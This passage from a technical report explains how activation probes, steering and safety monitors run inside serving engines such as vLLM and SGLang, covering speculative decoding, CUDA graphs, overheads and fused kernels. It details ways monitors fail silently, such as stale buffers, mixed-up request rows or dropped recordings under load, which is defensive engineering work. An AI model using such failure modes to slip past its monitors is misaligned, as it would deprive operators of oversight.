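| Vicuna-13B, Llama-160M | 1.88 | 2.45 | 2.96 | 1.61 times |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-0.6B | 3.86 | 3.97 | 4.26 | 1.11 times |
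| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-0.6B | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.28 | 1.06 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B | 4.91 | 4.78 | 5.00 | 1.00 times |

SD² helped most when the drafter was a poor match for the target, and it gave no speed-up for the Llama pair, whose drafter and target already agreed well. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning the drafter. But when Berdoz and colleagues froze the drafter for a smaller Vicuna model and trained only the steering, the number of accepted tokens still roughly doubled, so the target's states were useful even without fine-tuning.

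A steered target and its drafter resemble a poorly matched pair, so a drafter that reads the target's states might recover some of the lost acceptance. This is an extrapolation, because Berdoz and colleagues never steered the target's behavior. They describe activation steering as "largely unexplored" in speculative decoding.

A developer could also retrain the drafter on text and states from the steered target, or give a separate drafter its own steering vector. If steering changed the example's drafter to q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), its overlap with the steered target would return to 0.9 and the yield to 4.1 tokens. Safety doesn't depend on the accuracy of the drafter's vector, because the target's check corrects any mistake. The developer can therefore choose the strength that gives the highest acceptance rate.

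### Activations for rejected tokens

Drafting begins after prefill, so speculative decoding doesn't affect a probe that reads only the prompt, like Google's probe for cyber misuse, but it does affect one that also reads the model's answer, like Anthropic's.

When the target model checks a draft, it computes activations for every drafted token, including those the engine then rejects. If the engine accepts n of k drafted tokens, the pass produces n + 1 useful activations, including one for the last confirmed token, and k − n activations for discarded text. With four drafted tokens, an average of 18% of the activations are for discarded text at an acceptance rate of 0.9, and 54% at 0.6. A steered and monitored model could therefore produce more activations for discarded text than for the answer.

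Suppose a probe scores the five positions of one pass 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the engine accepts only the first drafted token. Only the first two scores are useful, and they give a running maximum of 0.3 and an average of 0.25. Including all five raises the average to 0.38 and the maximum to 0.9, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The drafter may well propose a harmful continuation that the target would almost never write, and the monitor would then flag the target for text it had rejected.

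The simplest solution is to wait until the engine has decided which tokens to accept, then add only the scores for those tokens. This requires briefly storing k + 1 numbers per request. A monitor that updates during the pass must instead save its earlier state and restore it after a rejection. Saving the state takes little memory for the streaming probes that Google and Anthropic describe, which store only a few numbers. But a monitor that has kept only the maximum score can't undo a mistaken update.

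Some engines check a tree of alternative drafts, as EAGLE-3 can. Several activations may then correspond to the same position in the answer, and those for the accepted tokens aren't necessarily next to each other. The monitor needs the engine's record of the accepted path through the tree to find them.

Once the monitor discards the rejected tokens, its readings should be as accurate as in ordinary decoding. An accepted token attends only to earlier tokens, which the engine has also accepted, so its activations match those from ordinary decoding on the same text, apart from rounding. Speculative decoding also preserves the distribution of answers, and therefore of probe scores, so the old threshold should still give the same false-alarm rate. These conclusions follow from the algorithm, not from measurements of probe accuracy under speculation.

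### Stopping an answer partway

A monitor that stops generation can score a token only after the engine computes that token's activations. In ordinary decoding, the engine samples a token in one pass and computes its activations in the next, so it has to hold back every token for one pass to keep flagged tokens from reaching the user.

Speculation can improve on this because the pass that accepts a drafted token also computes its activations, so the score can be ready before the engine sends the token. Only the last token of each round, which is either a replacement for a rejected draft or an extra token, has no score yet. At a yield of 4.1 tokens per pass, 3.1 already have scores on average. An engine that checks the scores before sending the tokens can cut the answer at the first flagged token and discard the rest of the round.

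If the monitor works more slowly, speculation lets more text through. In ORIGAMI, the GPU copies probe scores to the CPU between passes, as Blum and colleagues explain, because the engine already synchronizes with the CPU at that point. Suppose the monitor there needs one further pass before it can stop a request. Ordinary decoding would release one more token in that time, while speculation with four drafted tokens could release five. The delay in seconds is about the same, but the user gets more of the flagged answer. (Blum and colleagues tested vLLM's default configuration, in which speculation is off.)

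A similar problem arises when a probe switches steering on. Speculation makes no difference if the probe's output for each token controls steering for that token alone, at a later layer in the same pass. But if one flagged token should start steering for the rest of the answer, the target model has already checked the later tokens in that round without steering. The engine must either discard those tokens and generate them again, or allow up to k + 1 unsteered tokens after the flagged one, compared with one in ordinary decoding.

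### vLLM's hidden-state extraction

EAGLE-3 drafters need the target model's hidden states, so vLLM already had code to deliver them. Its developers reused that code to let operators save hidden states for other purposes. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes the design, which relies on a fake draft model.

An operator selects `extract_hidden_states` as the speculative method and lists the layers to save. vLLM sends the states from those layers to the fake drafter, which writes them into its own key-value cache instead of making predictions from them. A connector, a component vLLM normally uses to move cached data between machines, then copies this cache to a file. The file contains the token IDs and one vector per token for each chosen layer, and the response to the request includes the file's location.

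For an 8,000-token sequence on Qwen3-8B, these files take up 268 MB for four layers, too much to send back in an ordinary response. The states also take up GPU memory until the connector has copied them.

The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved states only for the prompt and made the engine wait for disk writes. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the current version writes files in the background and can include output tokens, although this is off by default. Extraction requires turning off chunked prefill, so one long prompt can delay other requests. It is also selected as the speculative method, which is a single setting, so operators apparently can't combine it with a real drafter.

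The feature reads hidden states but can't steer. By default it writes them to a file, which suits audits and offline analysis better than stopping an answer midway. It could also supply training data for probes. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small differences between vLLM's hidden states and those from Hugging Face's Transformers library can cause bugs. Training a probe on activations from the serving engine itself avoids that mismatch.

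IBM develops a competing plugin that reads and changes activations directly in vLLM. On its *vLLM.hook* page, IBM says the plugin is much faster than vLLM's extraction when a probe needs only the last token's state, with a delay that doesn't grow with prompt length. When the plugin saves every token's state, its values are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's extraction, and it avoids the extra GPU memory that extraction uses. IBM attributes that memory use to loading a draft model, but in Schmitt-Ulms's design the fake drafter's cache is a more likely cause.

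*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) also compares how many research methods each tool could support. Based on a survey of more than 600 papers, it gives vLLM's extraction a "programmability" of 12.23% and its own plugin 100%. The gap is plausible, since many methods need attention scores or have to change activations, but the plugin's developers chose the measure. The plugin's newest version, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), also works with recorded GPU graphs by default.

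*DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, from another competitor, ProjectDMX, reports that vLLM's extraction reduced prefill throughput by 20.4% for a single request and by 41.7% for a batch of 32. ProjectDMX's own tool, which saves many more kinds of activation, reduced it by 14.0% and 2.7%. Both comparisons come from developers promoting an alternative, but both indicate that using vLLM's extraction to read activations on live traffic slows inference considerably.

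## The cost of reading and changing activations inside a serving engine

A linear probe on a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide does about 8,000 operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model does about 16 billion, or two million times as many. Steering takes similarly little compute. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts one operation per entry of the steering vector if the developer has already multiplied the vector by its strength, and two if not. In Llama-2-7B, one operation per entry adds about 0.00003% to the model's computation.

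Published measurements range from no noticeable slowdown to losing nearly all of a server's throughput. Most of the difference comes from how a tool accesses the activations, especially whether the engine can keep using CUDA graphs.

### Why a hook doesn't run during a replay

To record a CUDA graph, the engine runs an ordinary forward pass in capture mode. *Foundry* (2026), a study of how engines start up, explains that CUDA records all the GPU operations and the dependencies between them during this pass. The engine can then replay the graph with a single launch, which helps most in decoding because each step consists of many short operations.

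In PyTorch, the framework most of these models use, a hook is a Python function. During the recording, Python runs the layers, so PyTorch calls the hook. During a replay, the GPU repeats the recorded operations and the layers' Python code doesn't run, so PyTorch doesn't call the hook. Suppose a hook adds 1 to a counter whenever layer 16 finishes. If the engine records a pass and then replays it 1,000 times, the counter is at 1 afterward.

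The simplest fix is to turn off CUDA graphs. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes code that uses a hook to read activations from vLLM, and it sets `enforce_eager=True` because the hook wouldn't run otherwise. This setting applies to the whole engine, so it slows down every request even if the operator monitors only one.

The slowdown depends on how much work the GPU has in each step. Suppose the GPU needs 8 milliseconds for a decoding step, and the CPU needs 20 milliseconds to launch the operations separately. The two overlap, so a step takes about 20 milliseconds in eager mode, 150% longer than the 8 milliseconds it takes with a graph. If a larger batch raises the GPU's work to 18 milliseconds, eager mode adds only 11%. The slowdown is therefore greatest with small batches, small models and fast GPUs.

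### Recording the probe along with the model

A tool can keep the graphs if its read is recorded in them. *ProbeX* adds an operation at the chosen layer to copy the residual stream into a buffer at a fixed memory address. The copy runs entirely on the GPU, so it is captured in the graph and runs on every replay. After each pass, the probe reads the latest activations from the same address.

Steering uses fixed buffers in the other direction. The recorded operation can be

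hᵢ ← hᵢ + sᵢv

where hᵢ is row i of the batch, v is the steering vector, and sᵢ is a strength that the GPU reads from a buffer. Before each replay, the engine writes new strengths into the buffer. Suppose a batch has three requests and only the second needs steering, at strength 2. Graphs exist only for certain batch sizes, so the engine may have to add a dummy row, just as it would run 31 tokens on a graph for 32 in an example from *CoRun* (2026). The buffer then contains (0, 2, 0, 0). At the next step the engine can steer a different row without changing the graph.

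*PreFT* (2026) uses this approach for a fine-tuning method that adjusts activations only while the model processes the prompt. Before each pass, vLLM identifies the rows that belong to prompts and writes a mask into a fixed buffer. PreFT puts the adjustment directly into the layer's code because a separate custom operation forced vLLM to split the graph, and the split added more time than the operation saved.

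EasySteer, a steering framework built on vLLM, has a fast mode that adds a single steering vector inside the full graph. Blum and colleagues found that this mode's overhead was similar to that of their own system, ORIGAMI. For more complicated steering, EasySteer splits the graph and runs Python code between the recorded segments, which reduced throughput by up to 39% and raised mean inter-token latency by up to 68%. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report in *EasySteer* that the framework is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier ones, but that comparison doesn't measure how much steering slows down plain vLLM.

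SGLang has added a general way to split graphs, which LMSYS calls a breakable CUDA graph. The engine records most of the pass and leaves breaks where ordinary Python can run. Because this needs no compiler, SGLang prepares its prefill graphs 3.8 to 5.2 times as fast as with the older compiler-based method. A hook could presumably run in one of these breaks, although EasySteer's results suggest that many breaks would slow the pass considerably.

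If an engine leaves the copy out of the recorded graph, for instance by reusing a version compiled without it, the buffer keeps its old contents and the probe scores them without raising an error. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that runs probes and similar detectors inside vLLM and guards against this problem. Its copy operation also writes the current step number. If that number is 57 when it should be 58, LMSM treats the check as failed and sends the user a fixed refusal.

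A faulty probe can go unnoticed because the run still finishes normally and produces plausible numbers. This happened with three of the probes that Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built to check attention caches for errors in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*. One overwrote its own results from layer to layer, another read uninitialized memory, and a third was placed on a code path that the model never used.

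### Matching rows to requests

A serving engine mixes tokens from many requests in one table, with one row per token, and the arrangement changes at every step. To find a probe's tokens, a tool needs the scheduler's order of requests, the number of tokens each request has already processed (c) and the number it will process in this step (n). Khatri (2026) gives the procedure in *Undercurrent*, an open-source library for running probes. The tool goes through the requests in order and assigns each one the next n rows. A request's first row is position c in its text, the next is c + 1, and so on. Any position at or beyond the length of the prompt belongs to the answer.

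| Request | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this step | Rows | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, generating an answer | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| B, processing a prompt | 8 | 4 | 1–4 | 8–11 |
| C, generating an answer | 17 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

If request A finishes in this step, request B's tokens start at row 0 in the next step. A monitor that stores its running score by row would then add B's activations to A's score.

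Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake by storing a monitor's state by row and not clearing it when a new request took over the row. Of 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and the server released 878 responses to harmful requests that the correct version had refused. When they stored the state by request, they found no mix-ups in 37,488 requests.

Code written for one request at a time can fail in the same way. The vLLM code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification* saves the last row of the table, which is correct for a single request but would always return C's activation in the example. Built-in engine features can have such bugs too. One SGLang user reported that hidden states were returned correctly for a batch of one, but when several prompts ran together, their hidden states came back attached to only one or a few of the outputs.

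A tool also has to read the right tensor. In vLLM's Llama models, a layer returns the MLP's output and the rest of the residual stream separately, because the next layer adds them in a fused kernel. For example, if the MLP's output is (0.5, −1) and the rest is (10, 4), the residual stream is their sum, (10.5, 3). Khatri warns that a simple hook takes only the first part, (0.5, −1). The code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* does this on Llama-3.1-8B, so by Khatri's account it saves the MLP's output. A probe trained on those values could still work, but a probe trained on the residual stream with ordinary research code would give meaningless scores on them. SGLang also returns the two parts separately, according to ProbeX, which adds them together in both engines.

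### Which GPUs hold the residual stream

Large models run on several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial sum of each layer's output. The GPUs then add these partial sums, and each keeps a copy of the full result. For example, if one of two GPUs computes (1, 0) and the other computes (2, 3), both end up with (3, 3).

A probe should read the residual stream after the GPUs have added their parts together. Every GPU then has the same copy, so the probe needs to read only one. Steering has to be applied on every GPU to keep the copies identical. It also has to come after the addition, because if eight GPUs each added the steering vector to their own part, the sum would contain the vector eight times.

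vLLM-Lens, a vLLM plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, follows this pattern, reading from one GPU and steering on all of them.

With pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. A single-layer probe can run on the GPUs that hold its layer. A probe that reads every layer, like Anthropic's, would have to pass a partial score from each group of GPUs to the next, but that score is only one number per token.

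Support for multiple GPUs varies. ORIGAMI works with tensor parallelism, and its developers tested it on up to eight GPUs. LMSM doesn't support any form of parallelism. Undercurrent has a check that prevents it from running with several workers, though the operator can override it.

### Reconciling the published slowdowns

The main measurements differ in what was read, how busy the server was and what counted as the slowdown. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) designed DMI-Lib, the ProjectDMX tool in the table, to copy activations out of the GPU in the background (*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*).

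| Tool | Task | Test conditions | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | Nine monitoring and steering methods, one at a time | Four models, server at full load | Throughput down 1.84% on average |
| ORIGAMI | Steering one layer | Llama-3.1-8B, full load | Inter-token latency up 1.2% |
| NNsight | Steering one layer | Same | Inter-token latency up 154% |
| TransformerLens | Steering one layer | Same | Inter-token latency up 443% |
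| EasySteer, eager mode | Four steering methods | Same | Inter-token latency up 148–510% |
| LMSM | Probes and feature detectors | 4B models, 1 to 128 requests at once | Throughput down at most 3.6% |
| ProbeX, recorded copy | Reading one layer | One request at a time | About 0% more time per token |
| ProbeX, eager mode | Reading one layer | One request at a time | Time per token up 194% in vLLM, 76% in SGLang |
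| vLLM-Lens | Saving one layer for every token | OPT-30B, 1,000 prompts | About 20% slower |
| DMI-Lib | Exporting every layer | 4B to 14B models, moderate load | About 6% more latency |

The results appear to disagree partly because they use different metrics. If a server keeps a fraction r of its throughput and nothing else changes, the time per token grows by 1/r − 1. LMSM also tested a version with a Python hook in eager mode, which kept 35% to 49% of normal throughput. That is 104% to 186% more time per token, and the top of that range is close to ProbeX's 194% for vLLM.

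Latency and throughput don't always match so well. Blum and colleagues found that NNsight and TransformerLens raised inter-token latency by 154% to 494% and reduced throughput by 85% to 99.8%. Even a 494% increase in the time per token would reduce throughput by only 83%, so something else must have reduced it too, such as slower prefill or fewer requests running in parallel. Khatri describes TransformerLens as research software that reimplements each model and has no abstraction for a serving request. The TransformerLens figures therefore measure the loss of most of vLLM's optimizations, not just CUDA graphs.

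vLLM-Lens seems to contradict ProbeX, because it lost only 20% even though, according to ProbeX, it forces vLLM into eager mode. The likely explanation is the workload. vLLM-Lens's developers used a 30-billion-parameter model and a large set of prompts, which kept the GPU busy for most of each step. ProbeX's 194% is for a single request, when the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the CPU. An operator of an interactive service with few simultaneous users should expect something closer to ProbeX's figure.

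With some tools, eager mode can be slow even when batches are large. EasySteer's eager mode more than doubled inter-token latency at full load, probably because it runs extra Python code at many layers.

IBM's vLLM Hook has changed too much for older measurements to apply. Yu and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own tool, found that exporting activations from every layer made each output token take five to eight times as long, because each hook waited for a copy to the CPU and prevented CUDA graph replay. Ko and colleagues have since rebuilt the plugin so that reading and steering happen inside the CUDA graphs by default. They describe the remaining decoding overhead as small but give no figures.

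Taken together, the tools that keep the CUDA graphs and do their work on the GPU cost a few percent at most for simple probes and steering. Overheads also add up when an operator runs several tools. ORIGAMI lost 9.7% of vLLM's throughput with six methods active at once. (The rates it gives for that test, 6,815 tokens per second with all six active and 7,435 with all six off, imply a slightly smaller loss of 8.3%.)

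Using a separate guard model instead of probes also adds serving time. Zhang and colleagues compared a set of probes in LMSM with Llama Guard 3, a guard model that checks finished answers. The probes increased serving time by 3.7% and Llama Guard 3 increased it by 9.6%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the server released harmful content for 1.7% of requests with the probes and 3.3% with Llama Guard 3. But the probes caused false refusals on 3.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% for Llama Guard 3.

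### Keep the activations on the GPU

Computing a score takes little time, but moving activations to the CPU can take a lot. If a model has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, exporting every layer at 16 bits takes

32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, per token

At 7,000 tokens per second, roughly the rate in ORIGAMI's test with six methods, storing the activations would take 1.8 GB per second, or about 159 TB per day. Storing one 4-byte probe score per token would take only 28 KB per second.

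A modern connection between GPU and CPU can carry 1.8 GB per second. DMI-Lib's 6% overhead suggests that exporting every layer is feasible if the copying happens in the background. Each captured activation first goes into a buffer in GPU memory, and a separate CPU thread collects it while the model continues. The buffer helps only if the CPU can keep up on average. Yu and colleagues overloaded the connection by capturing activations at 325 points in the model at once during prefill, when the GPU processes tokens fastest. Inference then took 575% to 726% longer than normal, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

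DMI-Lib lets the operator choose whether to slow the model down during an overload or leave some requests unrecorded. The second option suits research but not a safety monitor, since an attacker could try to send a harmful request when the server is busy.

Waiting for the CPU can reduce throughput more than the volume of data does. LMSM tested a version that evaluated a large feature detector on the CPU, and the server kept only 17% to 22% of its throughput at 128 simultaneous requests. The GPU and CPU had to wait for each other for each value that the rules needed. Turning off the vLLM features that don't work with CPU evaluation, such as preparing the next step while the current one runs, alone reduced throughput by 15% to 19%.

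LMSM therefore normally keeps both the score and the decision on the GPU. One small GPU program per set of rules updates every request's score and forces the model to end an answer if its score crosses the threshold. The CPU reads the records after the next pass has started. Zhang and colleagues found that the relative overhead also falls as models get larger, because the monitor's computation hardly changes while the model's grows. At 32 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 3.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.6% to 1.4% on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

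When a probe has to run on the CPU, the operator must decide whether the model should wait for it, and Undercurrent supports both options. Waiting holds up the whole batch, so a probe that takes 250 milliseconds on one conversation delays all the others by 250 milliseconds too. Khatri recommends against such waits on a busy vLLM server. If the model doesn't wait, the probe can't block the token it is checking. Even when a probe signals vLLM to stop a request, the engine responds only at its next scheduling step, so at least one more token is likely to appear.

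### Sparse autoencoders and switching monitors off

Unlike probes and steering vectors, sparse autoencoders can take up a lot of GPU memory. When Blum and colleagues ran five of them on Llama-3.1-70B, spread over four GPUs, the autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Their extra computation also slows the model down. Across four models, one autoencoder raised mean inter-token latency by 2.6% to 9.1%, and autoencoders on five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8%.

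The autoencoders take memory from the key-value cache, so the server can handle fewer requests at once. When Blum and colleagues turned off the five autoencoders and returned their memory to the cache, it grew from about 20,000 blocks to 30,000. At 16 tokens per block, the cache could hold about 160,000 more tokens, enough for about 13 more requests of 12,000 tokens, the length used in the test. The observed increase was close to this, from about 35 simultaneous requests to 50. Disabling the autoencoders raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the cache raised it by another 20%.

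An operator who needs only a few features can avoid most of this overhead. LMSM runs a transcoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes what an MLP computes) with 163,840 features, but its rules use only 15. Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560 numbers, so the weights for computing all the features would take 839 MB at 16 bits, while the weights for 15 take 77 KB. This works only if each feature's value can be computed separately. Some autoencoders keep only the strongest few features for each token, so the operator has to compute every feature to find the strongest.

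Switching a monitor on or off normally means restarting the engine, because the contents of a recorded graph are fixed. In Blum and colleagues' tests, a restart took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B. Recording graphs took about 70% of that time. The server answers no requests during a restart, and requests in progress lose their caches.

ORIGAMI avoids the restart by disabling individual operations inside the recorded graph, which takes microseconds. A disabled monitor has no measurable overhead. ORIGAMI also keeps a table with one bit for each combination of request and monitor, so different users in the same batch can have different monitors. The table sits in a fixed buffer, like the steering strengths in the earlier example.

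An operator could use ORIGAMI to keep a resource-intensive autoencoder loaded but inactive, and switch it on when lighter probes flag more requests than usual. To turn it back on, the engine has to take memory back from the cache. In the test, this interrupted 15 running requests, which the engine then had to process again. ORIGAMI is still a prototype. It doesn't strictly separate the memory of different monitors, and it doesn't check that an operator's own GPU code is safe to record.

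### Trillion-parameter models

The interpretability company Goodfire has collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified SGLang to put each activation into a buffer on the GPU, from which separate CPU threads move it to disk. On one machine with eight GPUs, the system processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten machines would process 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

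Saving one layer for those 3 billion tokens took about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token, so each machine had to write around 150 MB per second. That rate is far lower than in the 32-layer example, even though the model is more than a hundred times as large, because Goodfire saved only one layer.

Goodfire wanted the data to train a sparse autoencoder, which was easier than live monitoring because the texts already existed and the model only had to process them in prefill mode. Goodfire chose not to support CUDA graphs because they matter mainly for decoding. The company later used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's reasoning in real time, but it doesn't report how much this slowed generation.

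vLLM-Lens has also run on models of this size. Its developers applied three lie-detection probes to Kimi K2.5, which also has a trillion parameters, on 16 H100 GPUs. The evaluation covered 371 conversations and took under four and a half minutes. These two projects show that existing tools can read and steer trillion-parameter models. Apparently, nobody has published a comparison with normal serving speed at that size. LMSM's results suggest that the relative overhead would be small, but they stop at 32 billion parameters and a single GPU.

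### Official support in vLLM and SGLang

ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* counts dozens of requests in vLLM's issue tracker for access to activations. The official way to get them so far is `extract_hidden_states`, which saves activations to files. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM's documentation recommends the feature for training draft models, distillation and offline analysis. That list doesn't include live monitoring. For online use, vLLM's *extract hidden states* recommends keeping the files in memory instead of on disk and having the client delete them promptly.

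vLLM has no official interface for running a probe on each request and acting on the result. Its maintainers have reportedly held back because of concerns about speed, complexity and stability when many users share a server. The measurements above give some support to these concerns, since one hook can force the whole engine into eager mode and one slow probe can delay every user in a batch.

vLLM does let operators load their own code into its GPU workers, and both Undercurrent and IBM's plugin use this option. But the code then depends on parts of vLLM that can change without notice. Undercurrent checks the version when it starts and supports only vLLM 0.28. LMSM supports 0.19, and DMI-Lib's developers ran their tests on 0.17. An operator who adopts one of these tools may have to delay engine updates or adapt the tool each time.

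SGLang users can request hidden states along with the output. *Model Hooks*, a proposed page for SGLang's documentation, describes how an operator could list hooks in the server's settings, for example to log activations or export them to other tools. These are ordinary PyTorch hooks, so they would not run when the server replays a graph.

An engine update could also break a monitor that works today. *CoRun* notes that engines commonly use CUDA graphs for decoding and eager mode for prefill, which lets an ordinary hook read the prompt. SGLang can now record prefill in CUDA graphs too. If an operator turned this on, a prompt probe that relied on a hook could stop receiving activations. The monitor might then report that nothing was wrong, unless it checks for missing data, as LMSM does.

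## Fused kernels: values never stored and values that differ slightly

Even a monitor recorded in the CUDA graph can read only the values that the GPU writes to its main memory. Fused kernels write fewer of them, because moving data to and from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. As a result, they never store attention scores, and they leave the residual stream split across two tensors. Serving kernels can also add numbers in a different order from research code, which slightly changes the activations a probe reads.

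### How FlashAttention avoids storing the scores

An attention head compares each token's query vector q with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. The raw score for key c is s = q·k/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. The head then turns the raw scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of key c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_j)

An attention head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Some monitors need these weights, also called attention scores. For a 16,000-token prompt, each head in each layer has 16,000², or 256 million, weights, which would take 512 MB to store at 16 bits.

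FlashAttention computes the same output in blocks of keys. For each query, it keeps only the highest raw score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and an unfinished weighted sum of value vectors (O). For each new block, the kernel does the following:

1. It computes the block's raw scores and updates m.
2. It multiplies ℓ and O by exp(old m − new m), which puts the earlier terms on the new scale.
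3. For each new key, it adds exp(s − m) to ℓ, and adds the same number times the key's value vector to O.

After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ. Suppose the raw scores are 1 and 0 in the first block and 3 and 1 in the second. After the first block, m is 1 and ℓ is 1 + e⁻¹, or 1.37. In the second block, m rises to 3, so the kernel scales ℓ down to 0.19 and adds 1 + e⁻², which gives 1.32. The first key's weight is e⁻²/1.32, or 0.10, but the kernel has already discarded that key's raw score by the time it computes the final ℓ.

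Residual-stream probes are unaffected, because the head's output is the same apart from rounding.

### Monitors that need attention scores

The monitor Attention Tracker, which Ko and colleagues include as an example in IBM's vLLM plugin, does need the scores. It checks for prompt injection, meaning text in the input intended to override the model's instructions. It sums the attention from selected heads to the instructions, then divides that by the same heads' total attention to the instructions and the user's query. A low ratio suggests an attack.

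The plugin saves the queries and keys and recomputes the attention of the selected heads afterward. An example configuration for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model lists 41 heads and saves only the last token's query. For a 16,000-token prompt, the plugin therefore recomputes 41 × 16,000 = 656,000 attention weights. This should take little compute, although Ko and colleagues give no timings.

Recomputation takes more computation when a monitor needs scores throughout generation. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention for such monitors. Their kernel, FlashInspect, saves only the attention scores above a threshold τ. They use these scores in a jailbreak detector. In each block, the kernel keeps a key as a candidate if the key's share of the sum of exponentials so far is at least τ. After the last block, a second kernel computes the candidates' final weights and discards those below τ.

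In the first block of the example, the two keys have shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Both exceed τ = 0.2, so FlashInspect keeps them. In the second block, it keeps the key with a share of 0.76 and drops the one with 0.10. The final weights of the three candidates are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.76, so only the last remains.

This can't miss a key whose final weight is above τ. Later keys can only increase the sum of exponentials, so the key's weight was at least as high when the kernel first processed it.

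The weights for each query sum to 1, so at most 1/τ weights per query can reach τ. With τ = 0.01 and 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect therefore stores at most 16,000 × 100, or 1.6 million, entries per head and layer, compared with 256 million for the full table. About half of the full table is zeros, because tokens don't attend to later ones. The temporary list of candidates can be longer, so Blum and colleagues reserve 16 times as much space for it. If that space runs out, FlashInspect marks the request's output as incomplete. This never happened in their experiments, but a safety monitor should treat that mark as a failed check.

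Blum and colleagues tested FlashInspect on Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. FlashInspect raised mean inter-token latency by 4.9% and reduced throughput by 5.2%. Recomputing the scores raised latency by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%.

The guarantee covers individual scores but not their sums. Suppose a token spreads 80% of its attention evenly over 200 instruction tokens. Each instruction token gets a weight of 0.004, so with τ = 0.01 FlashInspect would save none of these weights, and Attention Tracker would wrongly indicate that the model was not attending to its instructions. Recomputing the scores works better for Attention Tracker. FlashInspect also can't yet select scores by token position.

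Operators may be able to avoid attention scores. IBM's plugin includes a probe that reads the residual stream at the last prompt token and estimates whether the model's next action will follow an injected instruction. Ko and colleagues don't compare its accuracy with Attention Tracker's.

### A residual stream in two parts

In vLLM, Llama layers return the MLP's output and the rest of the residual stream as separate tensors. A fused kernel in the next layer adds them and normalizes the sum. It writes out the normalized vector, which the attention block uses, and the sum, which becomes the new residual tensor. The full residual stream is therefore stored in memory only after the next layer has started. A tool can read it at that point or add the two tensors the layer returns itself.

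Using the MLP's output alone causes errors in some operations but not others. The table reuses the earlier example, with an MLP output of (0.5, −1), a remainder of (10, 4) and a full stream of (10.5, 3). For the three edits, it shows the stream after the engine adds the two parts.

| Operation | Applied to the full stream | Applied to the MLP's output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Score a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
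| Add the steering vector (0, 2) | (10.5, 5) | (10.5, 5) |
| Remove the direction (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (10, 3) |
| Add a vector along (0, 1) that is as long as the input | (10.5, 13.9) | (10.5, 4.1) |

A fixed steering vector can be added to either tensor, because the engine sums the two. Removing a direction from only one tensor leaves most of the signal in place. Steering that scales with the stream's norm is far too weak if the norm is computed from only one tensor.

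*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses that last kind of steering to make reasoning models check their work less. At each paragraph break, a hook in vLLM adds a vector whose length is a set fraction of the residual stream's length. The hook works on the sum of the two tensors. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method cut the tokens generated on GSM8K by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. It also shortened answers on larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters.

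An operator can check the read point by running the same text through the serving engine and through research code, then comparing the activations. *ProbeX* reports a cosine similarity of 0.9999 from this comparison, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the research code. That library's numbering differs by one, so the sum at layer L matches entry L + 1 in its list of hidden states.

The check has to be strict, because a tool that left out the latest MLP's contribution could pass a loose one. In the toy example, the MLP's output has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the full stream, while the stream without that output has a cosine similarity of 0.995. Comparing probe scores as well would catch an error along the direction that the probe uses.

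On several GPUs, even the sum of the two tensors can be wrong, because vLLM can leave adding up the GPUs' partial results to the same fused kernel. If one of two GPUs holds (0.2, −0.4) of the total (0.5, −1), a probe on that GPU would read (10.2, 3.6) instead of (10.5, 3). Reading the residual tensor after the fused kernel avoids the problem.

### Why the same prompt gives different activations

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230 because each step rounds back down, while 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240.

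Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that this order changes during serving mainly because the batch size changes. With a small batch, a kernel may split one long sum across several GPU cores to keep them busy, while with a large batch it can give each core a whole sum. A request's activations therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common theory that the differences come from GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order.

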